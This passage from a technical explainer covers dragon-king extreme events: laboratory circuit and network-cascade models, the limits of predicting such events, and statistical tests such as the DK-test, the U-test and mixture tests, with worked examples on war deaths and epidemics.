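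The diagram is qualitative, and its axes have no units. Sornette and Ouillon ask what coupling and heterogeneity mean in a given system, and they accept that some systems may need other parameters or more than two. The rat experiments varied only the coupling. Without a way to measure both properties, an analyst can't use the diagram to tell whether a particular financial market or fault network is in the region with dragon kings.

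### An experiment with two circuits

In *Predictability and suppression of extreme events in a chaotic system* (2013), Cavalcante, Oriá, Sornette and colleagues produced dragon kings in the laboratory. They built two nearly identical electronic circuits whose voltages and currents varied chaotically, and connected them so that one drove the other. The second circuit followed the first closely most of the time, but occasionally the two briefly diverged. The researchers recorded nearly a million divergences. On their scale, sizes from 0.04 to 1.8 roughly followed a power law with a density exponent of 2.0 ± 0.1, so the tail exponent b was about 1. They identified a separate peak above 2.4 as the dragon kings.

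The theory in the paper's supplement explains how one system produces both the power law and the events beyond it. The divergences begin near an unstable point, which works like the top of a ridge. Two balls dropped close together near the top usually land on the same side, and the gap between them widens as they roll down. If they land half as far from the top, the final gap is about twice as wide, but landing that close is half as likely. The chance of exceeding a given gap is therefore inversely proportional to the gap, which is a power law with b = 1. Occasionally the balls land on opposite sides and roll as far apart as the system allows, so all these events have nearly the same very large size.

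But Cavalcante and colleagues found that these giants are no more common than the power law predicts. The peak held about as many events as the power law's tail would have held if it had continued indefinitely. The tail would have spread these events over larger and larger sizes, but the circuits limit how large a divergence can get, so the events pile up near the maximum. Extrapolating the power law would have given roughly the right number of giant events and overestimated the size of the largest. The circuits show that a separate peak can form, but they aren't an example of extrapolation underestimating the danger, as the outbreak with R = 1.1 is.

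The researchers could also predict and prevent the largest divergences. Before each one, the state of the driving circuit stayed close to the unstable point for an unusually long time. They treated a distance of less than 0.50 from that point as a warning, a threshold they chose to minimise false predictions. While the distance was below the threshold, they applied a small correction to the second circuit, equal to about 3% of the system's size. The correction was on for only 1.5% of the time, and it eliminated the dragon kings while leaving the small and medium divergences unchanged.

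*Using reservoir computer to predict and prevent extreme events* (2020) later predicted and suppressed extreme events in simulations of the same kind of coupled circuits. It used a reservoir computer, a type of neural network that learns from a record of a system's behaviour.

In more recent models, coupled oscillators produce extreme events in other ways, but these models add little to the case for dragon kings. In *Extreme events in two-coupled chaotic oscillators* (2024), the average velocity of two oscillators becomes extreme when they occasionally move in step. The sizes of these events fit a single standard distribution from extreme value theory, and the paper leaves a possible link to dragon kings for later research. *Mechanisms for extreme events in position-dependent mass systems* (2026) finds a power law relating an oscillator's peak velocity to its effective mass in a different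 pair of coupled oscillators, and extends the model to a network. Because this power law doesn't describe how often events of each size occur, it cannot show whether the largest ones lie above a tail.

### Cascades in a network of weak and strong parts

Lin, Burghardt and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Organization of Dragon Kings*, studied failures in a simulated network of up to a million parts, each either weak or strong and linked to three others. At each step the computer picks one part at random. A strong part wears down and becomes weak, while a weak part fails and may start a cascade, because weak parts fail as soon as one neighbour fails. After the cascade, all the failed parts return to service, and each weak part that failed has a small chance of becoming strong. Wear and repair push the network towards a steady mix of weak and strong parts that nobody set in advance.

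The researchers compared two rules for when strong parts fail. If strong parts never fail, a cascade stays within one cluster of weak parts, and cascade sizes follow a power law that eventually falls off exponentially. If strong parts fail when two of their neighbours fail, the sizes again follow a power law, but a separate group of cascades causes more than 99.9% of the network to fail.

The giant cascades occur because a failing cluster can make the strong parts around it fail. A strong part fails if two of its links lead into the same failed cluster. This is unlikely for a small cluster, but the number of pairs of links grows roughly with the square of the cluster's size, just as a shared birthday quickly becomes likely as a group grows. Once one strong part fails, the cascade can enter another weak cluster, which makes further strong parts more likely to fail. The initial cluster size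 at which a giant cascade has a 50% chance of occurring grows only as the network's size to the power of about 0.59, so in a network 100 times larger, the first cluster needs to be only about 15 times larger.

Lin and colleagues then changed which parts were reinforced, while keeping the average rate of reinforcement the same. Reinforcing randomly chosen weak parts made giant cascades more common than under the ordinary repair rule, probably because the ordinary rule reinforces parts that have just failed, many of which belong to large clusters. When they instead sampled several weak parts, measured the cluster around each, and reinforced a part in the largest cluster, giant cascades became rarer by orders of magnitude, and other large failures also decreased.

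### Are dragon kings easier to predict?

Sornette expects dragon kings in general, including great earthquakes, to be more predictable than ordinary extremes. In 2026 he repeated the claim for political crises, where he wants analysts to look for a change of mechanism instead of extrapolating trends. Whether such a change is visible in advance depends on the mechanism.

A system that drifts slowly towards a bifurcation often gives warning. Suppose random shocks of strength σ push a system away from its normal state and it returns at rate k. In the simplest model, the variance of its fluctuations and the correlation between measurements a time t apart are

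$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2k}, \qquad \text{correlation} = e^{-kt}$$

Near many bifurcations, k falls towards zero. The system then recovers more slowly, its fluctuations grow, and successive measurements become more alike. Cavalcante and colleagues cite laboratory yeast populations in which such signs appeared before an abrupt change. Growing fluctuations can mislead, however, because under the formula stronger shocks also increase the variance, even when k stays the same and no bifurcation is near.

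The outbreak model has the same type of warning sign. Below the threshold, the average outbreak has 1/(1 − R) cases, which is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. If R rises slowly, health officials could see outbreaks getting larger before one takes off. If a mutation raises R from 0.5 to 1.5 at once, they would see no intermediate outbreaks. External shocks, such as the meteorite that killed the dinosaurs, also come without this warning.

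A system can also stay above its threshold indefinitely without producing a giant event. Rapallo and colleagues calculate that if each introduction of a disease has a 10% chance of taking off, it takes ten introductions on average to get an epidemic. There is a 35% chance that the first ten all die out, and those failures don't help predict when the epidemic will come. Sornette and Ouillon accept that some dragon kings may also occur at random times. Scientists could then estimate how often such events happen, but not when the next one will come.

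In the cascade model, one can predict where a giant failure might start but not when. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between successive intervals separating giant cascades, and the share of weak parts in the network was usually a poor predictor. However, the size of the first cluster to fail predicted very accurately whether a giant cascade would follow. An operator who mapped the clusters could reinforce the dangerous ones without knowing when they would fail.

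These results do not show that dragon kings are more predictable than other large events. When strong parts never fail, a cascade involves exactly the cluster in which it starts. Measuring that cluster would give the cascade's exact size, so the measurement works at least as well without dragon kings. When a dragon king occurs, however, a local measurement can predict the failure of the whole network, including parts that nobody examined. Predictions in both the cascade model and the circuits depend mainly on access to the system's internal state.

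False alarms are also a serious problem when events are rare. Suppose a dragon king occurs in one year out of 100, and a warning sign appears before 90% of dragon kings but also in 5% of the other years. Only about 15% of the warnings would then be correct. False alarms do little harm in the circuits, where the response is a small electrical correction, but the response to an earthquake warning might be to evacuate a city.

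A warning sign that works in one system may be useless in another. Sornette and Ouillon's list of warning signs includes both rising and falling correlation over time, so without a theory of the particular system an analyst could read a change in either direction as a warning. Cavalcante and colleagues used an alarm level of 0.50 in their experiment, but needed 0.32 to reproduce the results in their mathematical model of the same circuits. They could adjust both levels because they knew where the unstable point was and had recorded many giant events. In a system that has never produced a giant event, nobody can check which variable to watch or where to set the alarm. If an untested indicator shows nothing unusual, the system may be safe or the indicator may be the wrong one.

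## Statistical tests for events above a fitted tail

A dragon king has to lie above the tail of the background events, but chance can also put the largest event far above the fitted line. Statistical tests estimate how often chance would do this. Their null hypothesis is that all the events above the threshold come from the same distribution, usually a power law. The p-value is the probability that such a distribution would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If p is small, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis, and the largest events become candidates for dragon kings.

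*On the identification of Dragon Kings among extreme-valued outliers* (Riva, Neuman and Guadagnini, 2013) points out that researchers long identified dragon kings mostly by eye. They plotted events by size and rank and looked for ones far from the fitted line. Formal tests make the judgement repeatable, but each test still depends on the analyst's choices.

### The DK-test

Pisarenko and Sornette (2012), in *Robust statistical tests of Dragon-Kings beyond power law distributions*, designed the DK-test for samples of only a few tens of events. It compares the gaps between the largest events with the gaps between the smaller ones. The null hypothesis is that all n events above the threshold h follow one power law, whatever its exponent. If the analyst suspects the r largest events, the procedure is:

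1. Divide each size by h, take the natural logarithm, and rank the results from the largest, s₁, to the smallest, sₙ.
2. Calculate the spacing below each event, yₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁. The last spacing is the distance from the smallest event down to the threshold, so yₙ = sₙ.
3. Multiply each spacing by its rank to get zₖ = k·yₖ.
4. Divide the mean of the first r values of z by the mean of the rest:

$$T = \frac{\left(\sum_{k=1}^{r} z_k\right) / \, r}{\left(\sum_{k=r+1}^{n} z_k\right) / \, (n-r)}$$

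5. Find the probability that an F distribution with 2r and 2(n − r) degrees of freedom exceeds T. This is the p-value.

The F distribution is standard for ratios of this kind, and its degrees of freedom depend on the number of values in each mean. The journal article is the better source for programming the test, because the 2011 preprint by Pisarenko and Sornette defines each spacing as sₖ − sₖ₋₁, which would make the spacings negative.

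If sizes follow a power law with tail exponent b, their logarithms s follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance that s exceeds t is e^(−bt). The test works because this distribution is memoryless, meaning that among events with s above t, the excess s − t has the same distribution as s has among all the events.

The first gap, from the threshold to the smallest event, averages 1/(nb) because any of the n events could be the nearest. The lack of memory means that the same reasoning applies to the n − 1 events above it, so the next gap averages 1/((n − 1)b). The average gap keeps growing up to the last one, between the second-largest event and the largest, which averages 1/b. Multiplying each gap by its rank corrects for this growth, so every z has an exponential distribution with mean 1/b. The z values are also independent.

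Since 1/b is a common factor in the top and bottom of T, it cancels, and the analyst never has to estimate the exponent. Twice an exponential variable with mean 1 has a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The r values in the numerator therefore contribute 2r degrees of freedom and the others contribute 2(n − r), and the ratio of the two means has an F distribution by definition. With a single suspect, the p-value has a simple form:

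$$p = \left(1 + \frac{T}{n-1}\right)^{-(n-1)}$$

### Six events, the largest 20 times the second

Suppose a record contains six events with sizes 400, 20, 10, 5, 3 and 1.5. The threshold is 1, and the analyst suspects only the largest event of being a dragon king.

| Rank | Size | Logarithm | Spacing | Spacing × rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 5.991 | 2.996 | 2.996 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.996 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
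| 3 | 10 | 2.303 | 0.693 | 2.079 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.609 | 0.511 | 2.043 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.099 | 0.693 | 3.466 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 2.433 |

The last five values in the right-hand column have a mean of 2.282, so T = 2.996/2.282 = 1.31. With 2 and 10 degrees of freedom, p is 0.31. An event 20 times as large as the next one is therefore not significant.

The result is less unusual than it looks because the fitted tail is so heavy. The mean of 2.282 estimates 1/b, which implies a tail exponent of about 0.44. With that exponent, the largest event is at least 20 times the second largest with probability 20^(−0.44), or about 27%. Five spacings give only a rough estimate of the exponent, and allowing for this uncertainty raises the probability to 31%.

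Small mistakes in the calculation can greatly change the result. An analyst who uses the raw sizes instead of their logarithms gets p = 0.00005, because the test then compares the events with an exponential background instead of a power law. This mistake is easy to make with *R/stat_tests.R* (2019), which runs the DK-test in the statistical language R, because it takes exponential data and users must convert their data themselves. The analyst must also divide the sizes by the threshold before taking logarithms. If the same events were 400,000, 20,000 and so on, with a threshold of 1,000, taking logarithms without dividing would give p = 0.76.

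A misprint in a later paper, Wheatley and Sornette's *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), has a similar effect. The paper gives the statistic as a ratio of sums, but the F distribution applies only to the ratio of means. For the six events, the ratio of sums is 0.26, which would give p = 0.77.

Pisarenko and Sornette advise using only the top 20 to 30 events, because multiplying by rank magnifies small errors far down the list. A 1% error in the size of the 100th event changes its z by about 1, which is the average z when b is 1. However, the same error changes the z of the event just above it by almost as much in the opposite direction, so the two changes nearly cancel in the sum. A better reason to keep the list short is that the power law may not hold for smaller events.

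The test can also detect a tail that bends down. The top spacings are then too small, T falls below 1 and p approaches 1. Pisarenko and Sornette call the largest events dragon kings if p is below 0.10 and negative dragon kings if p is above 0.90, and they describe the 0.10 level as a convention. When the null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a fifth of samples from a pure power law would receive one of these labels.

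### The U-test

The U-test, from the same paper as the DK-test, measures how far each event lies from the fitted line, whereas the DK-test measures the gap below the suspected events. The null hypothesis of both tests is a single power law above h, but only the U-test requires the analyst to estimate the exponent.

The analyst chooses the threshold and the number of suspects, r, by looking at a plot, then estimates b by maximum likelihood from the n − r background events. The calculation counts the suspects only as r events larger than the biggest background event, so their exact sizes cannot distort the exponent. The estimate is the number of background events divided by the sum of their z values, which for the six events is 5/11.41, or 0.44.

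The fitted law gives the chance q that any one event is at least as large as the event of rank k. The p-value for that rank is the chance that at least k of the n events would be this large:

$$p_k = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}, \qquad q = e^{-\hat{b}s_k}$$

Pisarenko and Sornette write the same quantity with an incomplete beta function. The test is named after the uniform distribution, because putting a random value into its own cumulative distribution function gives a number uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

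For the largest of the six events, q is 0.072. The chance that at least one of six events is that large is p = 1 − 0.928⁶ = 0.36. The U-test therefore agrees with the DK-test here. Its p-value is less exact, though, because the formula treats the estimated exponent as the true one. The approximation improves as the sample grows.

The U-test gives a separate p-value for every rank, and an event can have a small p-value even if all the larger events are consistent with the fitted tail. If this happens at rank 35, the 35th-largest event cannot sensibly be called a dragon king. Pisarenko and Sornette interpret such results as a sign that the distribution changes slope.

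### Janczura and Weron's test

*Black swans or dragon kings?* (Janczura and Weron, 2011) proposes a test that works with any background distribution, not only a power law. The test uses the empirical distribution function, which gives the share of the data below each size. The null hypothesis is that the true distribution has the fitted tail.

The analyst first fits the curve to part of the upper tail. Janczura and Weron use the events between the largest 10% and the largest 1%. They leave out the top 1% because their fitting method, least squares, is sensitive to outliers. If P(x) is the fitted chance of exceeding x, the observed share of events at or above x should lie within

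$$P(x) \pm z\sqrt{\frac{P(x)\,[1-P(x)]}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. An event outside the interval counts as an outlier. For example, if the fit predicts that 10 of 1,000 events exceed some size, the interval runs from about 4 to 16 events.

The formula assumes that the number of events above x roughly follows a bell curve, which requires a sample of several hundred observations, according to Riva and colleagues. Fitting the range between the top 10% and the top 1% also needs a lot of data. A record of 95 wars would have only eight or nine in that range.

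Even with a large sample, the bell curve is a bad approximation for the largest event, which is usually the one of interest. The observed share of events at least that large is 1/n, which lies above the 95% interval whenever the fitted line predicts fewer than about 0.18 such events. If the line predicts 0.18 events, the chance of at least one is about 16%. So even if the fitted power law is exactly right, the largest event lies above the interval in about 16% of samples, instead of the intended 2.5%.

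Janczura and Weron checked their test with simulations, but only on the 4th-, 8th- and 12th-largest events, where the approximation is better. With the true power law, the 95% interval excluded the fourth-largest event in 4.1% to 4.8% of samples, close to the intended 5%. When they fitted the power law to the range from the top 10% to the top 1% of 1,000 observations, the exclusion rate was only about 2%. It was between 4% and 5% when they fitted the range from the top 25% to the top 2.5% instead.

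The intervals also apply to one size at a time, so an analyst who checks hundreds of events against 95% intervals should expect some to fall outside.

### Masking and swamping

Two dragon kings can be harder to detect than one. Suppose the second-largest of the six events is 380 instead of 20. Both 400 and 380 are far above the others, but the DK-test with r = 1 measures only the small gap between them. It gives p = 0.985, so by Pisarenko and Sornette's convention the event of 400 would be a negative dragon king. This error is called masking, and it occurs when an outlier left in the background hides another outlier.

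Setting r = 2 removes the masking and lowers p to 0.30. The U-test with two suspects gives p = 0.44 for the largest event and 0.10 for the second. Two events of about that size would be surprising among six, though one would not.

Swamping is the opposite error, in which an enormous event makes an ordinary one look like an outlier. Suppose the sizes are as in the original example, except that the largest event is 100 million. With r = 2, the DK-test gives p = 0.07. An analyst who took this at face value would call the top two events dragon kings, although the second is only 20 and the third is 10.

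Masking results from setting r, the number of suspected outliers, too low, and swamping from setting it too high. Wheatley and Sornette regard masking as the more serious error because it can prevent the analyst from finding any outliers. They compare four procedures. Three differ in how they choose the number of outliers, and the fourth models the outliers directly.

**Block tests** examine a fixed number, r, of suspected outliers together and classify either all of them or none of them as outliers. The DK-test is a block test. A block test uses the data efficiently when r is correct, but it cannot correct a wrong r.

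**Inward tests** start with the largest event. If it tests as an outlier, the analyst removes it and tests the next largest, stopping at the first event that does not test as an outlier. The number of events removed is the estimated number of outliers. A false alarm requires the first test to reject, so its probability is the significance level of a single test.

In an **outward test**, the analyst sets a maximum number of suspects, removes all but the smallest, and tests that one against the background. If it is an outlier, all the larger suspects count as outliers too. If not, it joins the background and the analyst tests the next larger suspect. Masking is less likely in this order because the larger outliers are absent from each test. But each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In samples of 50 with up to 10 suspects, Wheatley and Sornette had to set the significance level of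 each test at 0.018 to keep the overall level at 0.10.

**Mixture tests** fit a model in which each event comes from the background with probability 1 − w and from a separate group of large events with probability w:

$$f(s) = (1-w)\,b e^{-bs} + w\,\phi(s;\mu,\sigma)$$

Here φ is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, fitted to the logarithms of the sizes. The null hypothesis is w = 0. A likelihood ratio test compares how probable the data are under the best-fitting mixture and under the background alone. The number of events times w estimates the number of outliers, and the model also gives each event a probability of being an outlier.

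### Robust statistics

The inward, outward and block procedures need a number that measures how extreme an event is. Wheatley and Sornette compare several such numbers, all of them ratios, so the exponent cancels as it does in the DK-test. The symbols below stand for the same logarithms, ranked from the largest.

| Statistic | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-sum | (s₁ + … + sᵣ) / (s₁ + … + sₙ) | The r suspects with all the events |
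| Sum-robust-sum | (s₁ + … + sᵣ) / (sₘ₊₁ + … + sₙ) | The r suspects with the events below rank m |
| Max-sum | sⱼ / (sⱼ + … + sₙ) | One suspect with itself and all smaller events |
| Max-robust-sum | sⱼ / (sₘ₊₁ + … + sₙ) | One suspect with the events below rank m |
| Dixon | s₁ / sᵣ₊₁ | The largest event with the first one below the suspects |

The 2015 paper introduced the two robust statistics. They reduce masking by leaving the m largest events out of the denominator, where m is the largest number of outliers the analyst thinks possible. If m is too small, the outliers left in the denominator continue to mask one another, while too large a value discards good background data and reduces the test's power.

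These statistics don't have a p-value formula as simple as the DK-test's, so Wheatley and Sornette drew 50,000 samples without outliers to find how large each statistic becomes by chance.

In the six-event example whose two largest events are 400 and 380, the max-sum statistic gives p = 0.68 for the largest event. Max-robust-sum with m = 2 gives 0.50, and sum-robust-sum with r = m = 2 gives 0.35. Even the robust versions cannot make up for having only four background events.

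Wheatley and Sornette say the Dixon statistic is less prone to masking than the sum-sum statistic, but Li and colleagues rate the Dixon statistic's masking as severe. This disagreement matters most when r is too small. With r = 1, the Dixon statistic compares the largest event with the second largest, so a second outlier of similar size hides the first almost completely.

Which test works best depends on how the outliers are arranged. In one of Wheatley and Sornette's simulations, 45 background events followed a power law with b = 1, and five outliers clustered around 148 times the threshold. The inward test with max-robust-sum rejected the null hypothesis in only 4% of samples, while the mixture test, which tests for a cluster, rejected it in 95%. The robust statistic had removed masking in the denominator, but the largest event was still not very unusual on its own. Among 50 events with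 b = 1, there is about a 29% chance of at least one above 148 times the threshold. The power law predicts only a third of an event above that level on average, so five together were very unlikely.

When the five outliers were spread out instead, the inward test rejected in 95% of samples and the mixture test in 63%. A bell curve describes widely scattered outliers badly. It is also hard to fit to a single outlier, since one event gives no information about the spread of a group.

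The likely mechanism should therefore guide the choice of test. Major outbreaks of a disease with R = 1.5 in one town all reach about the same size, which favours a mixture test. Cascades that bring down almost an entire network would also favour a mixture test. If the largest events come from towns or networks of very different sizes, the outliers will be scattered, and an inward test is more suitable.

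However, the mixture test raises too many false alarms. At a nominal level of 10%, it rejected the null hypothesis in 14% of samples of 50 without outliers, and in 16% of such samples of 30 or 15. This is probably because μ and σ have no meaning when w is zero, which makes the usual p-value for a likelihood ratio invalid.

### What the analyst chooses by hand

None of these tests runs on the data alone. The table lists the main decisions.

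| Test | Where the background starts | Number of suspects | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DK-test | Threshold h | r, fixed in advance | How many background events to include |
| U-test | Threshold h, often by eye | r, by eye | Which ranks to take seriously |
| Janczura–Weron | Range of events used for the fit | None | Type of curve and confidence level |
| Block | Threshold h | r, fixed in advance | Statistic, and m if it is robust |
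| Inward | Threshold h | None | Statistic, and m if it is robust |
| Outward | Threshold h | Maximum r | Statistic, and a lower level for each step |
| Mixture | Threshold h | None | Shape of the group of large events |

Choosing the threshold h also sets the number of background events, because raising h removes events from the bottom of the list. The choice matters little for the six events. Raising h to 1.5, 3, 5 or 10 and counting only the events above it gives p-values between 0.27 and 0.32. The count must exclude the event exactly on the threshold, whose spacing is zero. Including it when h is 1.5 would lower p from 0.32 to 0.24.

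The choice of threshold matters far more when the tail is curved. On logarithmic axes, many real distributions are shallow at small sizes and steeper at large ones. A low threshold then includes events from the shallow part, which makes the fitted exponent too small. The fitted line passes above events that would stand out from a steeper one. Wheatley and Sornette point out that this masks outliers, just as leaving other outliers in the background sample does.

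Pisarenko and Sornette found that whether the largest American urban areas counted as dragon kings depended on the range of smaller areas they used for comparison. They suggested defining a dragon king relative to a stated number of the events just below it. This makes the claim precise but weaker, because an event can be a dragon king relative to the next 11 events and ordinary relative to the next 38. A forecaster still has to decide which of the two ranges to extrapolate.

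Choosing r by looking at the data creates a different problem, because the F distribution gives the right p-value when the number of suspects is fixed in advance. An analyst who sees a wide gap below the third-largest event and then sets r = 3 has chosen the test most likely to reject. Pisarenko and Sornette say that r should come from a preliminary study, but if that study uses the same events, the choice still depends on the data being tested. The geophysicists Main and Naylor, cited by Li and colleagues, argue that the search for dragon kings may itself introduce a hidden bias.

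### What a rejection means

A small p-value counts against the null hypothesis as a whole. That hypothesis assumes that the background follows a power law from the threshold to the largest sizes, that the exponent is the same throughout the record, that the events are independent, and that their recorded sizes are correct. A rejection can result from the failure of any of these assumptions.

The most obvious alternative explanation for an apparent dragon king is that the wrong curve was fitted to the background. Janczura and Weron fitted a stretched exponential, which has a thinner tail than a power law, to samples of 1,000 observations from two distributions with power-law tails. None of the samples contained dragon kings, yet the fourth-largest observation fell outside the 95% interval in more than half of them. They conclude that dragon kings are "a model dependent feature".

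The same thing can happen when the assumed background is a power law and the real one has a heavier tail, and checking the fit first does not reliably prevent it in a small sample. Wheatley and Sornette simulated samples of 30 events with no outliers, in which the logarithms of the sizes had a fatter tail than an exponential. In their example, a direct comparison of the two distributions failed to reject the exponential in half of the samples. An analyst who kept the exponential would then get false alarms from the outlier tests in 30% to 50% of cases, instead of the intended 10%.

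Pooling different kinds of events can have a similar effect. Suppose 90% of the events in a record follow a power law with b = 1 and 10% follow one with b = 0.5. A single power law fitted to a large sample will have an exponent of about 0.91, and events more than 10,000 times the threshold will be nearly five times as common as expected under the fitted law. Yet both populations have ordinary power-law tails, and neither has a special mechanism that starts to work only at large sizes.

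The DK-test also assumes that events are independent. An earthquake's aftershocks are much smaller than the main shock, so a catalogue covering a short period around one large earthquake will usually show a wide gap below it. Li and colleagues note that the record around the 2004 Parkfield earthquake may consist mostly of its aftershocks. If so, the z values in the test are not independent draws, and the F distribution doesn't apply.

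Riva and colleagues argue that the tests are not robust enough to diagnose dragon kings reliably, even when their assumptions hold. They generated 12 artificial signals from distributions with power-law tails, so every extreme value came from the same population as the rest. The DK-test, the U-test and Janczura and Weron's test all gave false positives for some of the signals. They say the same happened with independent data.

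The experiment shows that a rejection is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the tests are faulty. Riva and colleagues applied the DK-test to five tails that the other tests had already picked out, and it found dragon kings in three. The 12 signals have 24 tails, so about two false positives would be normal at the 10% level. Riva and colleagues also compared thousands of points with intervals meant for one point at a time. A fair test of reliability would count how often each procedure gives a false positive over many independent samples, as Wheatley and Sornette did for theirs.

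It is also a mistake to read the p-value as the chance that the event is ordinary. Janczura and Weron come close to this mistake when they write that events outside a 95% interval are dragon kings with 95% probability. The 95% is the share of ordinary events expected to fall inside the interval. As with warning signs, the share of rejections that are correct also depends on how common dragon kings are. If one record in ten contains a dragon king, and a test at the 10% level detects half of them, only about 36% of its rejections will be correct.

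Even a correct rejection shows only that an event is a king, because the calculation uses only event sizes. To show that the event is also a dragon, the analyst needs separate evidence of a mechanism, like that from the rat experiments. A high p-value doesn't rule out a dragon king, because the tests miss most dragon kings when there are few events.

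## How little the tests can detect with few events

A test can detect a single dragon king only if the event is enormous, because chance alone often puts the largest event in a heavy-tailed record far above the second largest. Sornette and Ouillon call finding one dragon king in a power-law tail a "daunting challenge". For a war, the required death toll works out to be close to the number of people alive.

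### How large a single dragon king has to be

Recall that under a power law, the ratio of the largest event, X₁, to the second largest, X₂, exceeds R with probability

$$P\left(\frac{X_1}{X_2} > R\right) = R^{-b}$$

The ratio is significant at the 5% level only if this probability is 1/20 or less, so R must be at least 20 to the power of 1/b. That is about 7 for b = 1.5, 20 for b = 1 and 400 for b = 0.5. A longer record improves the estimate of b but can't lower these thresholds, because they already assume that b is known exactly.

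When the analyst has to estimate b from the same events, the required ratio is higher. For a single suspect among n events, the DK-test gives p = (1 + T/(n − 1))^(−(n − 1)), where T is the logarithm of the ratio multiplied by the estimated exponent. Setting p to 0.05 and solving for the ratio gives

$$R = e^{T/\hat{b}}, \qquad T = (n-1)\left(20^{1/(n-1)} - 1\right)$$

With ten events, T has to be 3.55. The table shows how many times larger than the second-largest event the largest has to be.

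| Events in the test | b = 1.5 | b = 1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 61 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 11 | 35 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 26 | 660 |
| 50 | 7.8 | 22 | 480 |
| Exponent known exactly | 7.4 | 20 | 400 |

In the earlier example of six events, the largest would have needed to be about 230,000 instead of 400 to be significant.

The exponent affects the required ratio much more than the number of events does. With b = 0.5, going from 10 events to 50 cuts the ratio from 1,200 to 480, while keeping 10 events and raising b to 1 cuts it to 35. The tests are therefore weakest for the heaviest tails, which already allow for the worst catastrophes.

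### The chance of detecting a mechanism

Suppose an amplifying mechanism multiplies the largest event by M, and the analyst knows b. The test detects it if the original ratio was at least 20^(1/b)/M, so the power of the test is

$$P\left(\frac{X_1}{X_2} > \frac{20^{1/b}}{M}\right) = 0.05\,M^{b}, \quad \text{up to a maximum of 1}$$

With the war exponent of 0.53, the test has a 17% chance of detecting a mechanism that makes the largest war ten times deadlier, and a 57% chance if the mechanism makes it a hundred times deadlier. Detection is certain only if the war becomes at least 285 times deadlier. With an exponent of 1, the chance of detection is 50% for a factor of 10 and 100% for a factor of 20.

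With ten events and an estimated exponent, the chance of detecting the hundredfold increase falls from 57% to about 46%, while the chance for the tenfold increase hardly changes. Comparing the largest event with the fitted line instead of with the second-largest event doesn't help here. In a long record with b = 0.53 known, that comparison has about a 16% chance of detecting the tenfold increase and about a 45% chance of detecting the hundredfold one.

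The formula also overstates the chance of detection, because it assumes that the mechanism acts on the event that was already the largest. If it acts on a random event, the result is usually large but not an outlier. On the fitted line, the median war above the threshold has about 26,000 battle deaths. Multiplying this by 100 gives 2.6 million, and about two of the other 50 wars should be larger. If the mechanism multiplies one random war out of 51 by 100, the chance of a significant ratio is at most about 6%, compared with 5% when there is no mechanism.

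### A war would need billions of deaths

Suppose the next war is larger than the Second World War, which killed 16.6 million soldiers. If the exponent is exactly 0.53, the new war would need 4.7 billion battle deaths, 285 times as many, to be statistically significant. The threshold would be 2.5 billion if the exponent were one standard error higher, and 11 billion if it were one standard error lower.

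The DK-test, which estimates the exponent b from the data, would detect a new war as a dragon king only if it caused about nine billion deaths. The estimate uses every spacing except the one below the new war, so it counts the Second World War twice, once for its own size and once as the minimum size of the war above it. This lowers the estimate of b to about 0.49.

Nine billion is more than the eight billion people alive. A war that killed all of them would be about 480 times as large as the Second World War. Its p-value would be 0.038 if b were known to be 0.53, but about 0.053 in the DK-test, so the DK-test at the 5% level could not classify even that war as a dragon king. The largest death toll the war data could record is lower still, because they count only soldiers.

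Population size limits what the tests can detect in any record of deaths. If no event can kill more than C people, the largest event can reach significance on its own only if the second-largest is smaller than C divided by 20^(1/b). For wars, with b = 0.53 and a limit of eight billion deaths, that threshold is 28 million. Once one war has killed more than that, no later war can reach significance on its own.

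The limit may also take effect long before everyone is dead. In their study of escalation, Clauset and colleagues suggest that one reason very large civil wars tend to de-escalate may be that the country runs short of people able to fight.

An analyst could allow for the limit by testing against a power law that stops at eight billion. A very large war is then less likely under the null hypothesis, so the required toll falls to about 1.7 billion. But this assumes that the tail stays straight all the way to the limit. If it bends down earlier, a smaller war would be surprising, but the record doesn't show where any bend begins.

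The same problem arises in the epidemic model, which is known to have a dragon-king mechanism. In a town of 100,000 people with R = 1.1, an outbreak that takes off infects about 17,600, and the small outbreaks follow a power law with b close to 0.5. To be significant, the large outbreak has to be 400 times the size of the second largest, so no other outbreak can have passed 44 cases. About 5% of the outbreaks that die out pass 44 cases. With 20 such outbreaks on record, the chance that at least one passed 44 cases is two in three, and in that case the test cannot detect the epidemic.

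### Power in simulations

Wheatley and Sornette simulated samples, some with more than one dragon king, to measure the power of several tests. The background events followed a power law with b = 1, and the significance level was 10%. For the scattered outliers, they multiplied the largest background event by random factors with a median of 32. The sizes of the other outliers in the table are multiples of the threshold. Each percentage is the share of 5,000 samples in which the test rejected the null hypothesis.

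| Events | Outliers | Inward | Outward | Block | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One, near 1,100 | 64% | 30% | 69% | 9% |
| 30 | One, near 1,100 | 72% | 45% | 75% | 8% |
| 15 | One, near 55 | 30% | 25% | 30% | 14% |
| 50 | Five, clustered near 150 | 4% | 91% | 38% | 95% |
| 30 | Three, clustered near 150 | 8% | 72% | 36% | 96% |
| 15 | Three, clustered near 55 | 4% | 42% | 13% | 93% |
| 50 | Five, scattered | 95% | 96% | 98% | 63% |
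| 30 | Three, scattered | 88% | 87% | 90% | 50% |
| 15 | Three, scattered | 63% | 63% | 66% | 37% |

The inward column uses the max-robust-sum statistic, the outward column max-sum, and the block column sum-robust-sum. The block test had an advantage because it was given the correct number of outliers.

The first row shows how much less the tests detect when the exponent is unknown. The chance that 50 events from a power law with b = 1 include one at least 1,100 times the threshold is only 4.5%, so someone who knew the exponent would reject the null hypothesis at the 10% level every time. The inward and block tests have to allow for an unknown exponent. The inward test rejected the null hypothesis in 64% of samples and the block test in 69%.

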